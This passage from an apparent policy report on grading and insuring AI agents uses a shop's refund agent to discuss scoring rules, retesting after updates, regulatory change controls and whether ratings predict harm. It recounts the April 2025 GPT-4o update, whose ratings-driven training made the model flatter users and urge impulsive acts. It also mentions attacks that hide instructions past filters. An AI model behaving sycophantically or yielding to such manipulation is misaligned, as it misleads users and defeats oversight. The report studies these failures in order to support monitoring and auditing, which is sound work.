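The deduction resembles the fire schedule's, extended to four parts. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

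Which rule is best depends on how the parts work together. If each score is read as the chance that the part does its job, and the chances are independent, the two agents would prevent these shares of the harm:

| How the parts work together | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 25, 25, 25, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each prevents a different quarter of the harm | 80% | 80% |
| All four must work | 41% | 20% |
| Any one is enough | 99.8% | 100% |

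Simply adding the scores for each part is right when the parts deal with separate harms. When every part is necessary, the sum is too high for an agent with uneven scores. When the parts back each other up, it is slightly too low.

Some of the shop agent's protections depend on each other, such as an alarm, which is useless if nobody can stop the agent. Others back each other up, so a reviewer may catch what the filter misses. Stress tests don't prevent any harm themselves. If an agent gets 25 for safeguards and 5 for stress tests, its safeguards passed simple checks but failed under attack, so the high safeguards score shouldn't make up for the low stress-test score. A 5 for governance is less alarming if everything else works.

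Food inspectors in Britain already limit how far good areas can make up for a bad one. They score hygiene, the building and management separately, with higher scores for worse results. A business needs a total of 15 or less, and no more than 5 in any area, to get the top rating, according to the Food Standards Agency's *component scores explained*. Blackpool Council's *food hygiene rating scheme* gives the example of a business with a total of 30, which would normally get a 3 but gets a 2 if one of its scores is 15.

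This deduction is much gentler than capping the total at four times the worst part. Under the strict cap, a one-point error in the worst part changes the total by four points, and the shop gains nothing by improving any other part. The deduction rewards improvement in every part, though the choice to deduct half the gap rather than a third is arbitrary.

For the shop's agent, the best compromise is probably to combine the deduction with a limit like the one in food ratings, so that an agent scoring less than 10 for safeguards or stress tests can't get better than Class C.

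### Cutting the total into classes

A more hazardous agent should need more protection for the same class. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) likewise calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels of autonomy. The minimum scores might be:

| Class | Low hazard | Medium hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| B | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 60 |
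| D | Below 30 | Below 45 | Below 60 |

The even agent, with 80 points, gets an A at medium hazard. If the shop removed the refund limit, the hazard would become high, which alone would drop the agent to a B, and the agent would also lose the points for the limit. The uneven agent would get an A under a plain sum, but after the deduction it gets a B if governance is its weak part and a C if the stress tests are.

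Grouping scores into classes hides differences too small to be meaningful. OWASP warns that its scores only rank flaws, so users shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4 when both are Critical. But it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the two scores fall on opposite sides of a class boundary. This is hard to defend, since scores near a boundary are no more accurate than others. A rater could avoid the problem by publishing the score's likely range alongside the class.

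The range for a combined score can be wider than it seems when the individual scores are correlated. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) gives an example of two simulated agents in a chain, whose scores of 0.913 and 0.906 multiply to a combined score of 0.827. Both scores come from the same 300 test cases and have a correlation of 0.71. If they are equally uncertain, the range for the combined score is about 31% wider than it would be if their errors were independent.

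### A second mark for the strength of the evidence

A low score for stress tests could mean that the agent failed them or that nobody ran them. In both cases, an agent with 20 in each of the other parts gets 60 before the deduction, and the food-style limit then keeps it out of Classes A and B. An insurer would want to test the untested agent but would probably refuse the one that failed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale for how sure an auditor is, meant for companies that develop the most advanced models:

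| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests over a few weeks or months, and largely the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mostly the auditor's own evidence, gathered over months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

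A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, not a safer company, so an auditor at level 3 could be very sure that a company's safeguards are bad. Level 4 is infeasible today, according to the paper, and even level 1 costs far more than the $22,000 premium in the earlier example. A rater of ordinary products would need a cheaper scale, such as one that goes from reviewing only documents, to testing the running version, to testing plus months of monitoring.

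The main argument for a second mark is that missing evidence is not always a bad sign. Proeve reports that policyholders resist giving insurers their internal data because they worry it could be used against them in a claim dispute. A new product may also not have had time for many tests. If the rater treats both gaps as failures, a buyer can't tell which products would be worth testing.

But with a second mark, a company with a bad product might refuse the tests because it would rather get "not enough evidence" than a D. Many buyers would look only at the letter, and the rest would have to decide for themselves whether a B on strong evidence is better than an A on weak evidence. The alternative, which OWASP uses by default, is to give no credit without proof. This gives companies a good reason to produce evidence.

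The rater could publish the evidence mark and also reserve Class A for agents whose running version it has tested itself. Refusing the tests would then always carry a penalty, and buyers could still tell "C, documents only" from "C, tested". This seems better than a single mark, as long as the class and the evidence mark always appear together.

### What the grade for one system leaves out

The grade describes one agent in one use and doesn't account for the volume of use. An A-rated agent with 10 million conversations a year may cause more total harm than a D-rated one with 1,000. An insurer still has to allow for exposure and for defects in a foundation model that multiple agents share.

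The grade also doesn't cover what happens when agents interact. IMDA warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone. In one of its examples, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both could do what their operators intended and earn an A, and the first would still promise customers refunds that the second blocks.

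## Keeping a rating valid when the system changes

Six kinds of change can make the grade of the shop's refund agent wrong, and the shop won't always know about them:

| What changes | Example | How the shop finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The provider retrains it | Only if the provider announces it |
| Instructions | The shop rewrites its refund policy | It made the change itself |
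| Tools and permissions | The agent can now issue gift cards | It usually made the change, but a software supplier can add functions too |
| Safeguards | Someone loosens a filter | It controls its own filters but not the provider's |
| Users and tasks | Customers start asking for medical advice | It has to read the conversations |
| Known attacks | A researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions | It has to follow security research |

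In the last case the agent is exactly the same as before, but more people know how to cheat it.

A change in a connected system can also make an agent less safe. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one AI system scores how risky surgery is for each patient, and a second uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. If the first system's maker recalibrates it on data from newer patients, its scores may become more accurate, but the second system's warnings may get worse because its maker tested it with the old scores.

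### Tying a rating to a version

The rater can start by recording exactly what it tested, including the model's name, the text of the instructions, the permissions and each filter's settings. Software can compare this record with the running system every day, but it will miss a change to the model if the provider keeps the old name.

An expiry date limits how long a missed change can distort the grade. If such changes happen at random times, they go unnoticed for six months on average with yearly tests and for about six weeks with quarterly ones.

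A re-rating trigger suspends the grade until somebody checks the system again. For the shop's agent, the triggers might be a new foundation model, a higher refund limit, the loss of a safeguard, or a leak of customer data. If the list is too strict, the shop may put off security fixes to keep its grade. The rater could therefore allow urgent repairs immediately, as long as a test follows within two weeks.

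A partial retest repeats only the tests whose results a change could affect. After raising the refund limit, the shop would need to repeat the tests of the payment software and of manipulative conversations, but not those of the shutdown alarm. A new foundation model calls for a much broader retest because any answer may change.

The shop can also release a new version to 1% of customers first. The other 99% stay on the old version, and its grade still applies to them. If something goes wrong, the shop can roll back, as long as the model's provider still offers the old model. Rolling back doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

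### From quarterly audits to provider telemetry

Triggers only work if somebody notices the change. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to get better at this in two stages.

The first stage relies on frequent audits. An initial audit covers the agent's technical safeguards and the operator's routines and legal policies. Testers then repeat the performance evaluations and red teaming about every quarter, using the latest methods. Auditors check all the controls again every year. Each audit could have two rounds, with time in between for the operator to fix problems. An operator that doesn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover.

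These audits take a lot of work, but they should teach insurers which controls reduce losses and which tests predict them. In the second stage, insurers would get much of their information from telemetry, the data that a system automatically sends about its own operation. Model providers and cloud companies already hold much of it. Trout and colleagues list signals that could reveal several of the changes in the table:

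- The model version in use would show that the provider or the operator has switched models.
- Records of tool calls would show what the agent does, how often it makes payments or changes data, and whether it still stops for human approval when it should.
- The provider could report whether its content filter is on and how often it blocks requests. A sudden rise in blocked requests might mean an attack.
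- Summaries of the agent's answers by topic would show whether its job is changing, for example from customer support to financial advice.
- The structure of the instructions and the ratio of input to output text could show that the operator has redesigned the product.
- Usage patterns and rate limits would help measure exposure, and the age of the access keys would say something about the operator's security habits.

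These signals are better at detecting change than at detecting harm, so somebody still has to check a sample of the refunds.

Monitoring also creates evidence that both sides can use if they disagree. It can show which version was running and who approved it, but Mondaq warns that gaps in the logs or known problems visible in the telemetry could become grounds for disputing a claim.

Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that monitoring pays off. The quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios was 29% below the market average, and some leading specialists combine insurance with monitoring services. But a group chosen for its low loss ratios would be below average even if insurers differed only by luck.

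Trout and colleagues expect that riskier and more unusual products would still need audits, but that telemetry would make it affordable to insure many smaller firms.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a useful test of these procedures because OpenAI later described its checks in detail. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

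By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testers doing a partial retest should therefore run it on the whole new version, even if they have approved each change separately.

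Suppose a rater had graded ChatGPT before the update. Its possible triggers and checks would have worked very differently:

| Trigger or check | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Yearly expiry | Almost certainly not, because the update lasted about five days |
| Quarterly test on a random day | Probably not (about a 5% chance of falling in those days) |
| Any new model version | It would have suspended the grade, if the rater knew about the update |
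| OpenAI's existing tests | No, the results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small group of users | No, they seemed to like the new version |
| Doubts among expert testers | Yes, before release |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Probably, before release |
| User complaints | Yes, but only after the release |
| The telemetry listed above | It would have shown a new version, but probably not the flattery |

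The version trigger depends on the provider disclosing its updates. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A shop that used the model would have had no reason to retest its agent.

OpenAI's small trial failed because it measured the wrong things: users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. Training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so it isn't surprising that users in the trial liked it. A larger trial with the same measures would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

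Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. A rule letting such doubts block a release would have stopped the update, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about harmless updates. It has still promised to block releases on such grounds in future, even when the numbers look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, announce subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try new versions first.

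A rater of the shop's agent might have had a better chance of noticing. If the more agreeable model gave in to pushy customers more often, the long, manipulative conversations in the rating schedule could have shown a rise in wrong refunds, even without a test for flattery. But the rater would have had to run those conversations during the five days.

### Three legal rules for changing an approved product

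Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and AI already have rules on which changes need a new approval. These rules wouldn't normally cover an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds, but raters could borrow from them.

| | US medical devices | UN Regulation 156 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Devices that use AI | Vehicle software | High-risk AI systems |
| Allowed without new approval | Changes in an approved plan, made by the plan's methods | Updates that don't affect the vehicle's approval | Changes planned in the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose |
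| Needs new approval | Most other significant changes | Updates that do affect it | A "substantial modification" |
| Status in late 2026 | In use | In force, with amendments under discussion | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

In the United States, makers of AI medical devices can get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The maker submits a plan with three parts: a list of specific changes, the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

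Suppose a program finds fractures in X-rays from two makes of scanner. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on new images and extend it to a third make, as long as it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a separate set of test images. If the retrained program finds only 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also couldn't let the program start looking for tumours, because every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

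The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device include a small number of changes that the maker can specify and test. It will also consider plans for devices that update automatically, preferably within clear limits. A maker that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the device seized. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 and lists it as final. The guidance isn't binding, although the law behind it is.

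The GPT-4o update would have been hard to fit into such a plan. OpenAI could have listed the training changes, but it didn't foresee their combined effect on the model's behaviour.

Vehicle makers also need approval for each type of vehicle before they can sell it, and many now update the software of cars already on the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 22, 2021, is meant to keep the software compliant with the vehicle's approval, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

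The regulation uses an identification number for the software that matters for the approval. itemis' *UNECE R156* says the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions a number covers. The maker also has to assess whether each update affects the approval or requires extending it, including updates a workshop installs by cable. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System (SUMS)* says the maker must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

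A document on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* page clarifies when makers must assign identification numbers under the first series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group was still discussing in May 2026 how long approvals stay valid and how to number them after software updates.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer that makes such a change can become legally responsible for the system as its new provider.

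One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also starts using the tool for internal promotions and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights, or if the vendor replaces the foundation model with a newer version. Vendors can partly avoid the question by describing many future changes in the first assessment, whereas the FDA wants plans for future changes to be short and specific.

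The EU's duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, for systems classified by their use and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines exempt routine updates, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. His paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from such an exemption. But he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

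A rater could combine these ideas in a short agreement for the refund agent. The shop could change product descriptions freely. It could switch to a new model once the new version had passed the refund and data-leak tests, and the rater would record the new configuration under a new number. A higher refund limit would always require a new rating.

### What retesting costs

The remaining problem is how thoroughly to test each new version. Suppose the shop's agent changes every month, and the rated version fails once in 2,000 conversations. A full retest uses 4,000 conversations and costs $5,000, about as much as the evaluation in the earlier pricing example. A light retest uses 400 and costs $500. If failures are independent, the two compare like this:

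| | Full retest | Light retest |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that raise an alarm | 5 or more | 2 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of noticing that failures have doubled | 37% | 6% |
| Chance of noticing a tenfold rise | Nearly 100% | 59% |
| Cost of 12 retests | $60,000 | $6,000 |

Full retests every month would cost almost three times the $22,000 premium from that example and would still miss most updates that double the failure rate. They would also have a roughly even chance of raising at least one false alarm during the year. Light retests are affordable but would be likely to detect only a disastrous update.

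Choosing the conversations carefully can help more than adding more. If the agent fails once in 200 refund disputes, a light retest made up entirely of disputes has a 37% chance of detecting a doubling in those failures, the same chance the full retest has of detecting a doubling in failures overall. It would provide almost no information about leaks of customer data, so the rater would have to vary the subject or accept the risk of missing them.

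Raters could also share some of the work. When a provider updates a foundation model, thousands of products change together, so raters could test the new model thoroughly once and warn all the products' owners of any problems. Each owner would still have to test its own instructions, tools and safeguards with the new model.

Small changes can also add up. If each of 12 updates in a year makes failures 10% more common, the agent fails about three times as often by the end of the year. A rater that compares each version only with the one before will probably never notice, because even a full retest is unlikely to detect a 10% rise. A full retest that compares the last version with the one that originally earned the grade would have about a 75% chance of detecting the increase. The FDA has a similar safeguard. When a maker seeks clearance for a device because it resembles an older one, the new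 device is compared with the older device as the FDA cleared it, before any changes made under the older device's plan.

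## Checking whether AI ratings predict harm

Retesting keeps a grade up to date, but it doesn't show that well-graded systems cause less harm. To find that out, somebody has to compare the grades with what happened afterwards. There are two things to check:

- Ranking is about order. If systems graded D go on to have more incidents per unit of use than systems graded A, the grades rank them correctly.
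- Calibration is about size. If a rater gives a group of systems a 1% chance of an incident within a year, about 1% of them should have one.

A rating can rank systems correctly and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a rater expects incidents at 1% of systems rated A and 4% of systems rated D, and the real figures are 2% and 8%. The ranking is right, and an insurer can fix the calibration by doubling every estimate. A rater that gave every system the same average risk could be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone choose between products.

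The risk score that Xu and colleagues calculate from an agent's actions is mainly useful for ranking. An insurer has to refit a formula for each kind of work to turn the score into a probability of failure. Letter grades such as those in the AI Safety Index aren't probabilities, so researchers can check only their ranking.

### What cyber security ratings predict

Cyber security ratings are the closest precedent, because they grade fast-changing software from outside. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard work out which internet addresses belong to a firm, scan them for problems such as outdated software, and combine the results into a score. Insurers that write more than half of the world's cyber insurance premiums use Bitsight's data, according to Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October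 2022).

Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, studied about 12,000 of its cyber insurance clients from 2018 to 2021. It took each firm's Bitsight rating at the start of a year and counted the attacks that led to an insurance notification or claim during that year. The data covered almost 16,000 company-years with an incident rate of 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents. Firms with lower ratings had more of them:

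| Bitsight rating | Incidents compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 |

The ranking was right in all five bands, although the top two hardly differed. But the overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor. How quickly a firm patched its software predicted incidents better, as did three other components that Bitsight had given less weight. Bitsight planned to use these results when it updated its formula. A formula revised this way needs to be tested on later incidents, because the earlier ones were used to revise it.

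For individual components, risk sometimes fell as the grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and often averaged several grades together, which makes the scale look smoother than the raw data.

Company size could explain part of the pattern. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, from April 2023, describes a similar study, conducted with Marsh McLennan, of about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021. Incident rates ranged from 1.6% for firms with revenue below $100 million to 9.9% for those above $1 billion. That sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's best and worst bands. Big firms also have more computers for a scan to find faults in, so a rating could seem to predict incidents partly because it reflects size.

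The SecurityScorecard study found seven factors that predicted incidents. The strongest was the security of laptops and other devices. Some factors still predicted incidents among firms of similar size, so size doesn't fully explain the results. But none did among the 559 firms with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion. SecurityScorecard's total score was not among the seven. It was a leading predictor only in arts and entertainment, where the sample had 172 organisations and six or seven incidents. The report gives correlations but not how many times riskier a badly rated firm is.

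Neither report names a funder. Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data in either study, and Bitsight (2022) calls the first study independent. But the rating companies supplied the ratings and use the results to promote them, and five of the nine people on the SecurityScorecard project worked for that company. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* also gives the sample as 365,000 organisations, but that is how many organisations Bitsight supplied ratings for, and Marsh McLennan studied a different number.

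Bitsight's own study covered 27,458 companies and 2,671 breaches over two years. Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. Bitsight also reports an analysis by Verisk that put the probability of a breach below 1% for ratings of 700 or more and at nearly 3% for ratings under 500. Someone could check those probabilities against later breaches.

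### Academic studies and weaker results

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compared 257 American hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 similar hospitals that did not. The ratings came from Bitsight and partly depend on past breaches. Choi and Johnson therefore replaced each hospital's ratings for the year after a breach with its last rating before the breach, to avoid mistaking the breach's effect on the rating for a prediction of the breach.

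Each extra point on the rating went with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, or about 45% lower odds for 100 points. This supports the ranking, but the study's probabilities are no use for calibration. The predicted chance of a breach in a year is 49% for a hospital rated 300, with a 95% interval from 22% to 77%. For ratings of 450 or more, the interval included zero. In the sample, 44% of hospitals had a breach at some point because of how the researchers selected them. Those 257 breached hospitals were only about 5% of the roughly 4,800 the researchers started from. The yearly risk for low-rated hospitals is also inconsistent within the paper, at 14% to 33% in the summary and 38% to 49% in the main text.

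Some evidence concerns a different outcome from the one a buyer cares about. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organisations to study botnet infections, in which attackers secretly control a firm's computers. One of the three researchers worked for Bitsight. But Campanelli, in *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach* on Bitsight's website, presents the results as evidence about breaches.

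Even among attacks, factors that predict one kind of harm can predict another poorly. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) found key differences between victims of ransomware and victims of other cyber incidents. Marsh McLennan found that faulty encryption settings correlated more strongly with ransomware than with its clients' incidents. A grade for the shop's refund agent could likewise predict wrong refunds well and data leaks badly, so the rater should check each harm separately.

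Stronger precautions can even correlate with more harm. *STRisk* (2024) cites a study in which firms that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of a breach. Security spending probably doesn't cause breaches. Firms that expect attacks may spend more, and firms with better tools may discover breaches that others miss.

Scans also miss much of what happens inside a firm, such as how many of its computers have software that detects and responds to attacks. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25% increase in the share of computers with this software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Sarabi and colleagues note that many small firms run everything on rented cloud servers, so a scan has little to assess.

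### How many systems a test needs

Suppose A systems have a 1% chance of an incident in a year and B systems have 2%. The number of systems needed in each class to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that does. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300, so the rater needs 4,600 systems in total and has to follow them for a year.

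The same formula gives very different answers for other pairs of rates:

| Incident rates | Systems in each class | Expected incidents in both classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 17 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 190 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 70 |

Detecting that one rating class has twice the incident rate of another takes about 70 incidents, however rare they are. Comparing neighbouring classes takes far more data than comparing the best and worst, which may be why so many studies of property and cyber ratings compare the best and worst. The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies.

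Checking calibration takes a lot of data too. If a rater gives each of 2,300 systems a 1% chance of an incident, it should expect 23 incidents, but anything from 14 to 33 would be unsurprising. Even a count close to 23 would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 0.6% or as high as about 1.4%.

These figures assume that incidents are independent, but shared defects break that assumption. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If q is the chance of a shared failure in a given year, the variance of the average loss never falls below

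q(1 − q) × (average in a bad year − average in a normal year)²

The same formula works for incident rates. Suppose 1% of systems have an incident in a normal year and 20% do in a year with a shared failure, and each year has a 5% chance of a shared failure. The observed annual rate then has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, however many systems there are. That variation would obscure a difference of one percentage point between A-rated and B-rated systems. A rater can reduce the problem by comparing A-rated and B-rated systems that run on the same foundation model, much as the researchers in Alabama compared neighbouring houses.

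### Signals that arrive before losses

A rater that can't wait for 70 losses could use events that happen more often. None of them is useful until somebody shows that it goes together with real harm:

| Signal | Example for the refund agent | What it has to correlate with |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | A reviewer stops a wrong refund just before payment | Wrong refunds that the shop pays |
| Blocked actions | The payment software rejects a $5,000 refund | Harmful actions that get through |
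| Later red-team findings | New testers trick the agent six months after the rating | Losses from real attacks |
| Forecasts registered in advance | The rater predicts the number of wrong refunds next quarter | The actual number, and eventually the rarer, costlier losses |

Counting near misses could save a lot of time. If they are 30 times as common as losses and also twice as frequent in B systems, the rater would need about 80 systems in each class instead of 2,300. However, a shop with attentive reviewers will record more near misses than one that checks nothing. The rater would therefore need to know how many mistakes each shop catches, and can learn this from the planted refunds in the rating schedule.

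Ranking AI systems by their number of blocked actions can make the safer system look riskier. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 wrong refunds. The first agent's filter blocks 900 and the second agent's filter blocks 500. The first agent has more blocked actions but makes 100 wrong refunds, compared with 500 for the second.

Later red teaming provides a fairer check if the testers don't know the original grade, test the version that received it, use attacks that weren't in the rating test, and spend the same effort on each system. Without data on real attacks, the comparison can show only whether one test predicts another. It also reveals little about mistakes that systems make when no one is attacking them.

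Registering a forecast publicly stops a rater from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. Researchers can score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. But if 1% of systems have an incident, forecasting 1% for every system scores 0.0099 and forecasting zero scores 0.0100, so the score barely distinguishes a calibrated forecaster from one who never predicts an incident. Raters should therefore start by forecasting common failures, and check later whether those who predict them well also predict rare ones well.

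### What public incident data leave out

The index of incidents and use described by Trout and colleagues shows how far public data fall short of what a rater needs. They averaged four incident series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. The disclosures include figures such as counts of banned accounts. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and business spending on models, with double weight on the spending.

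Trout and colleagues tested the 80% fall in incidents per unit of use by removing one data series at a time, and the fall stayed between 69% and 89%. When they removed two at a time, incidents per unit of use still fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and the remaining company disclosures had very little data for 2023.

These checks show that no single series produces the fall, but they can't detect a bias that several series share. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports and volunteers. Public attention can inflate its count, while journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much larger. If so, recorded incidents per unit of use have fallen partly because journalists report a smaller share of incidents.

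Company disclosures have a different bias, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them. They also count prevented harm together with actual harm, much like the blocked refunds. The only comparison within one company shows a far smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while messages to ChatGPT grew by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

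Even a perfect version of this index would describe the whole industry, not individual products. To check a grade, a rater needs to know which version of the system caused each incident, what grade that version had that day, how much it was being used and what the harm cost. The rater also needs usage figures for systems that had no incidents.

### The proposal for a database at NIST

In September 2026 Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed a federal AI incident database at NIST, the US standards institute. It would have two tracks:

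- The voluntary track would collect routine incidents and near misses. Its model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year because it removes their names and gives them some protection from enforcement. NIST could start this track without new legislation.
- The mandatory track would collect severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which firms might otherwise hide. It would probably need a law to define which incidents count, set a deadline and protect the reports from use in lawsuits. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

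Trout and colleagues also recommend a voluntary database at NIST. CSIS treats this as part of a remarkable consensus, but the two proposals aren't entirely independent. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the CSIS research, and one of Trout's co-authors works there. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff want regulators to make companies report incidents in a standard form. Their support is stronger evidence of agreement because they are sceptical of insurers as AI regulators.

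CSIS argues that firms can share AI incidents more safely than cyber incidents, because news that an agent approved a false invoice doesn't help attackers much. That is true of ordinary mistakes, but a report explaining how hidden instructions got past a filter could help an attacker as much as details of a software flaw.

Developers and insurers would learn a lot from the database about how agents fail, but it would not be enough to check ratings. CSIS expects actuaries to estimate base rates once incidents accumulate, but they would also need to know how much the agents were used. Careful firms may report more incidents, which would make well-rated products look worse than they are. Once names are removed, nobody can match an incident with a grade unless NIST has already recorded the product's grade and version. Alternatively, insurers could pool their customers' claims, as Trout and colleagues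 suggest, and match them with grades before removing the names.

### Matching harm to the right version

Suppose the refund agent gets a B in January. An update in March suspends the grade, and after a new test the agent gets a C in April. In May the shop discovers that the agent paid a wrong refund in February. The shop should record that refund under the B, along with all the conversations the agent handled while it had that grade. The conversations between the update and the C belong to neither grade. The shop can only do this if it keeps dated records of versions, because harm can take a long time to surface. SecurityScorecard, for example, warns that data breaches can take many months to be discovered.

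Using the January grade for the whole year makes a good rating look weaker than it is. In the earlier example, A systems had a 1% incident rate and B systems had 2%. If updates have moved a fifth of each group to the other group's level of risk, the observed rates are 1.2% and 1.8%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,400 systems in each class instead of 2,300.

A bad grade can also prevent the harm it predicts. If shops whose systems get a D quickly add refund limits, those systems may finish the year with few losses, and the rating will seem wrong even though it worked. A good grade can raise losses if a shop responds by sending its agent more customers. Counting incidents per conversation, and recording each one under the grade that version had at the time, largely solves both problems.

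The tests can change too, as AIUC-1's do every quarter, so pooling results from different editions would mix ratings based on different tests. A rater could leave a core set of tests unchanged for several years and publish those results separately. It would have to keep the core tests secret so that developers can't train on them.

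## Who issues ratings, who pays and how scores are gamed

A rater with good tests can still publish inaccurate grades if the companies it grades pay its fees, can take their business elsewhere, or control what information it gets. The clearest example is the mortgage securities that credit rating agencies graded AAA before the 2008 financial crisis. Like AI systems today, these securities were new and had hardly any loss history.

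### AAA mortgage securities before 2008

A mortgage security pays investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Banks divided each pool of loans into slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted.

Moody's gave its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007, according to the official US inquiry's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). It later downgraded 83% of those it had graded that highly in 2006, most of them to junk.

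Much of the data behind the grades came from other products or from a stronger housing market. Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, until late 2006. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Banks also bundled slices of mortgage securities into new securities. Moody's rated these using its earlier grades for the slices instead of examining the loans. It estimated how likely the slices were to fail together using data from the previous 20 years, when house prices had mostly risen.

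The top slice's risk depends heavily on that last estimate. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose that 32% of borrowers default in a national housing slump, which has a 10% chance of happening, and that only 2% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 5%, but the top slice now has about a 10% chance of losing money. A rater that treats all customers of one foundation model as independent would make the same mistake.

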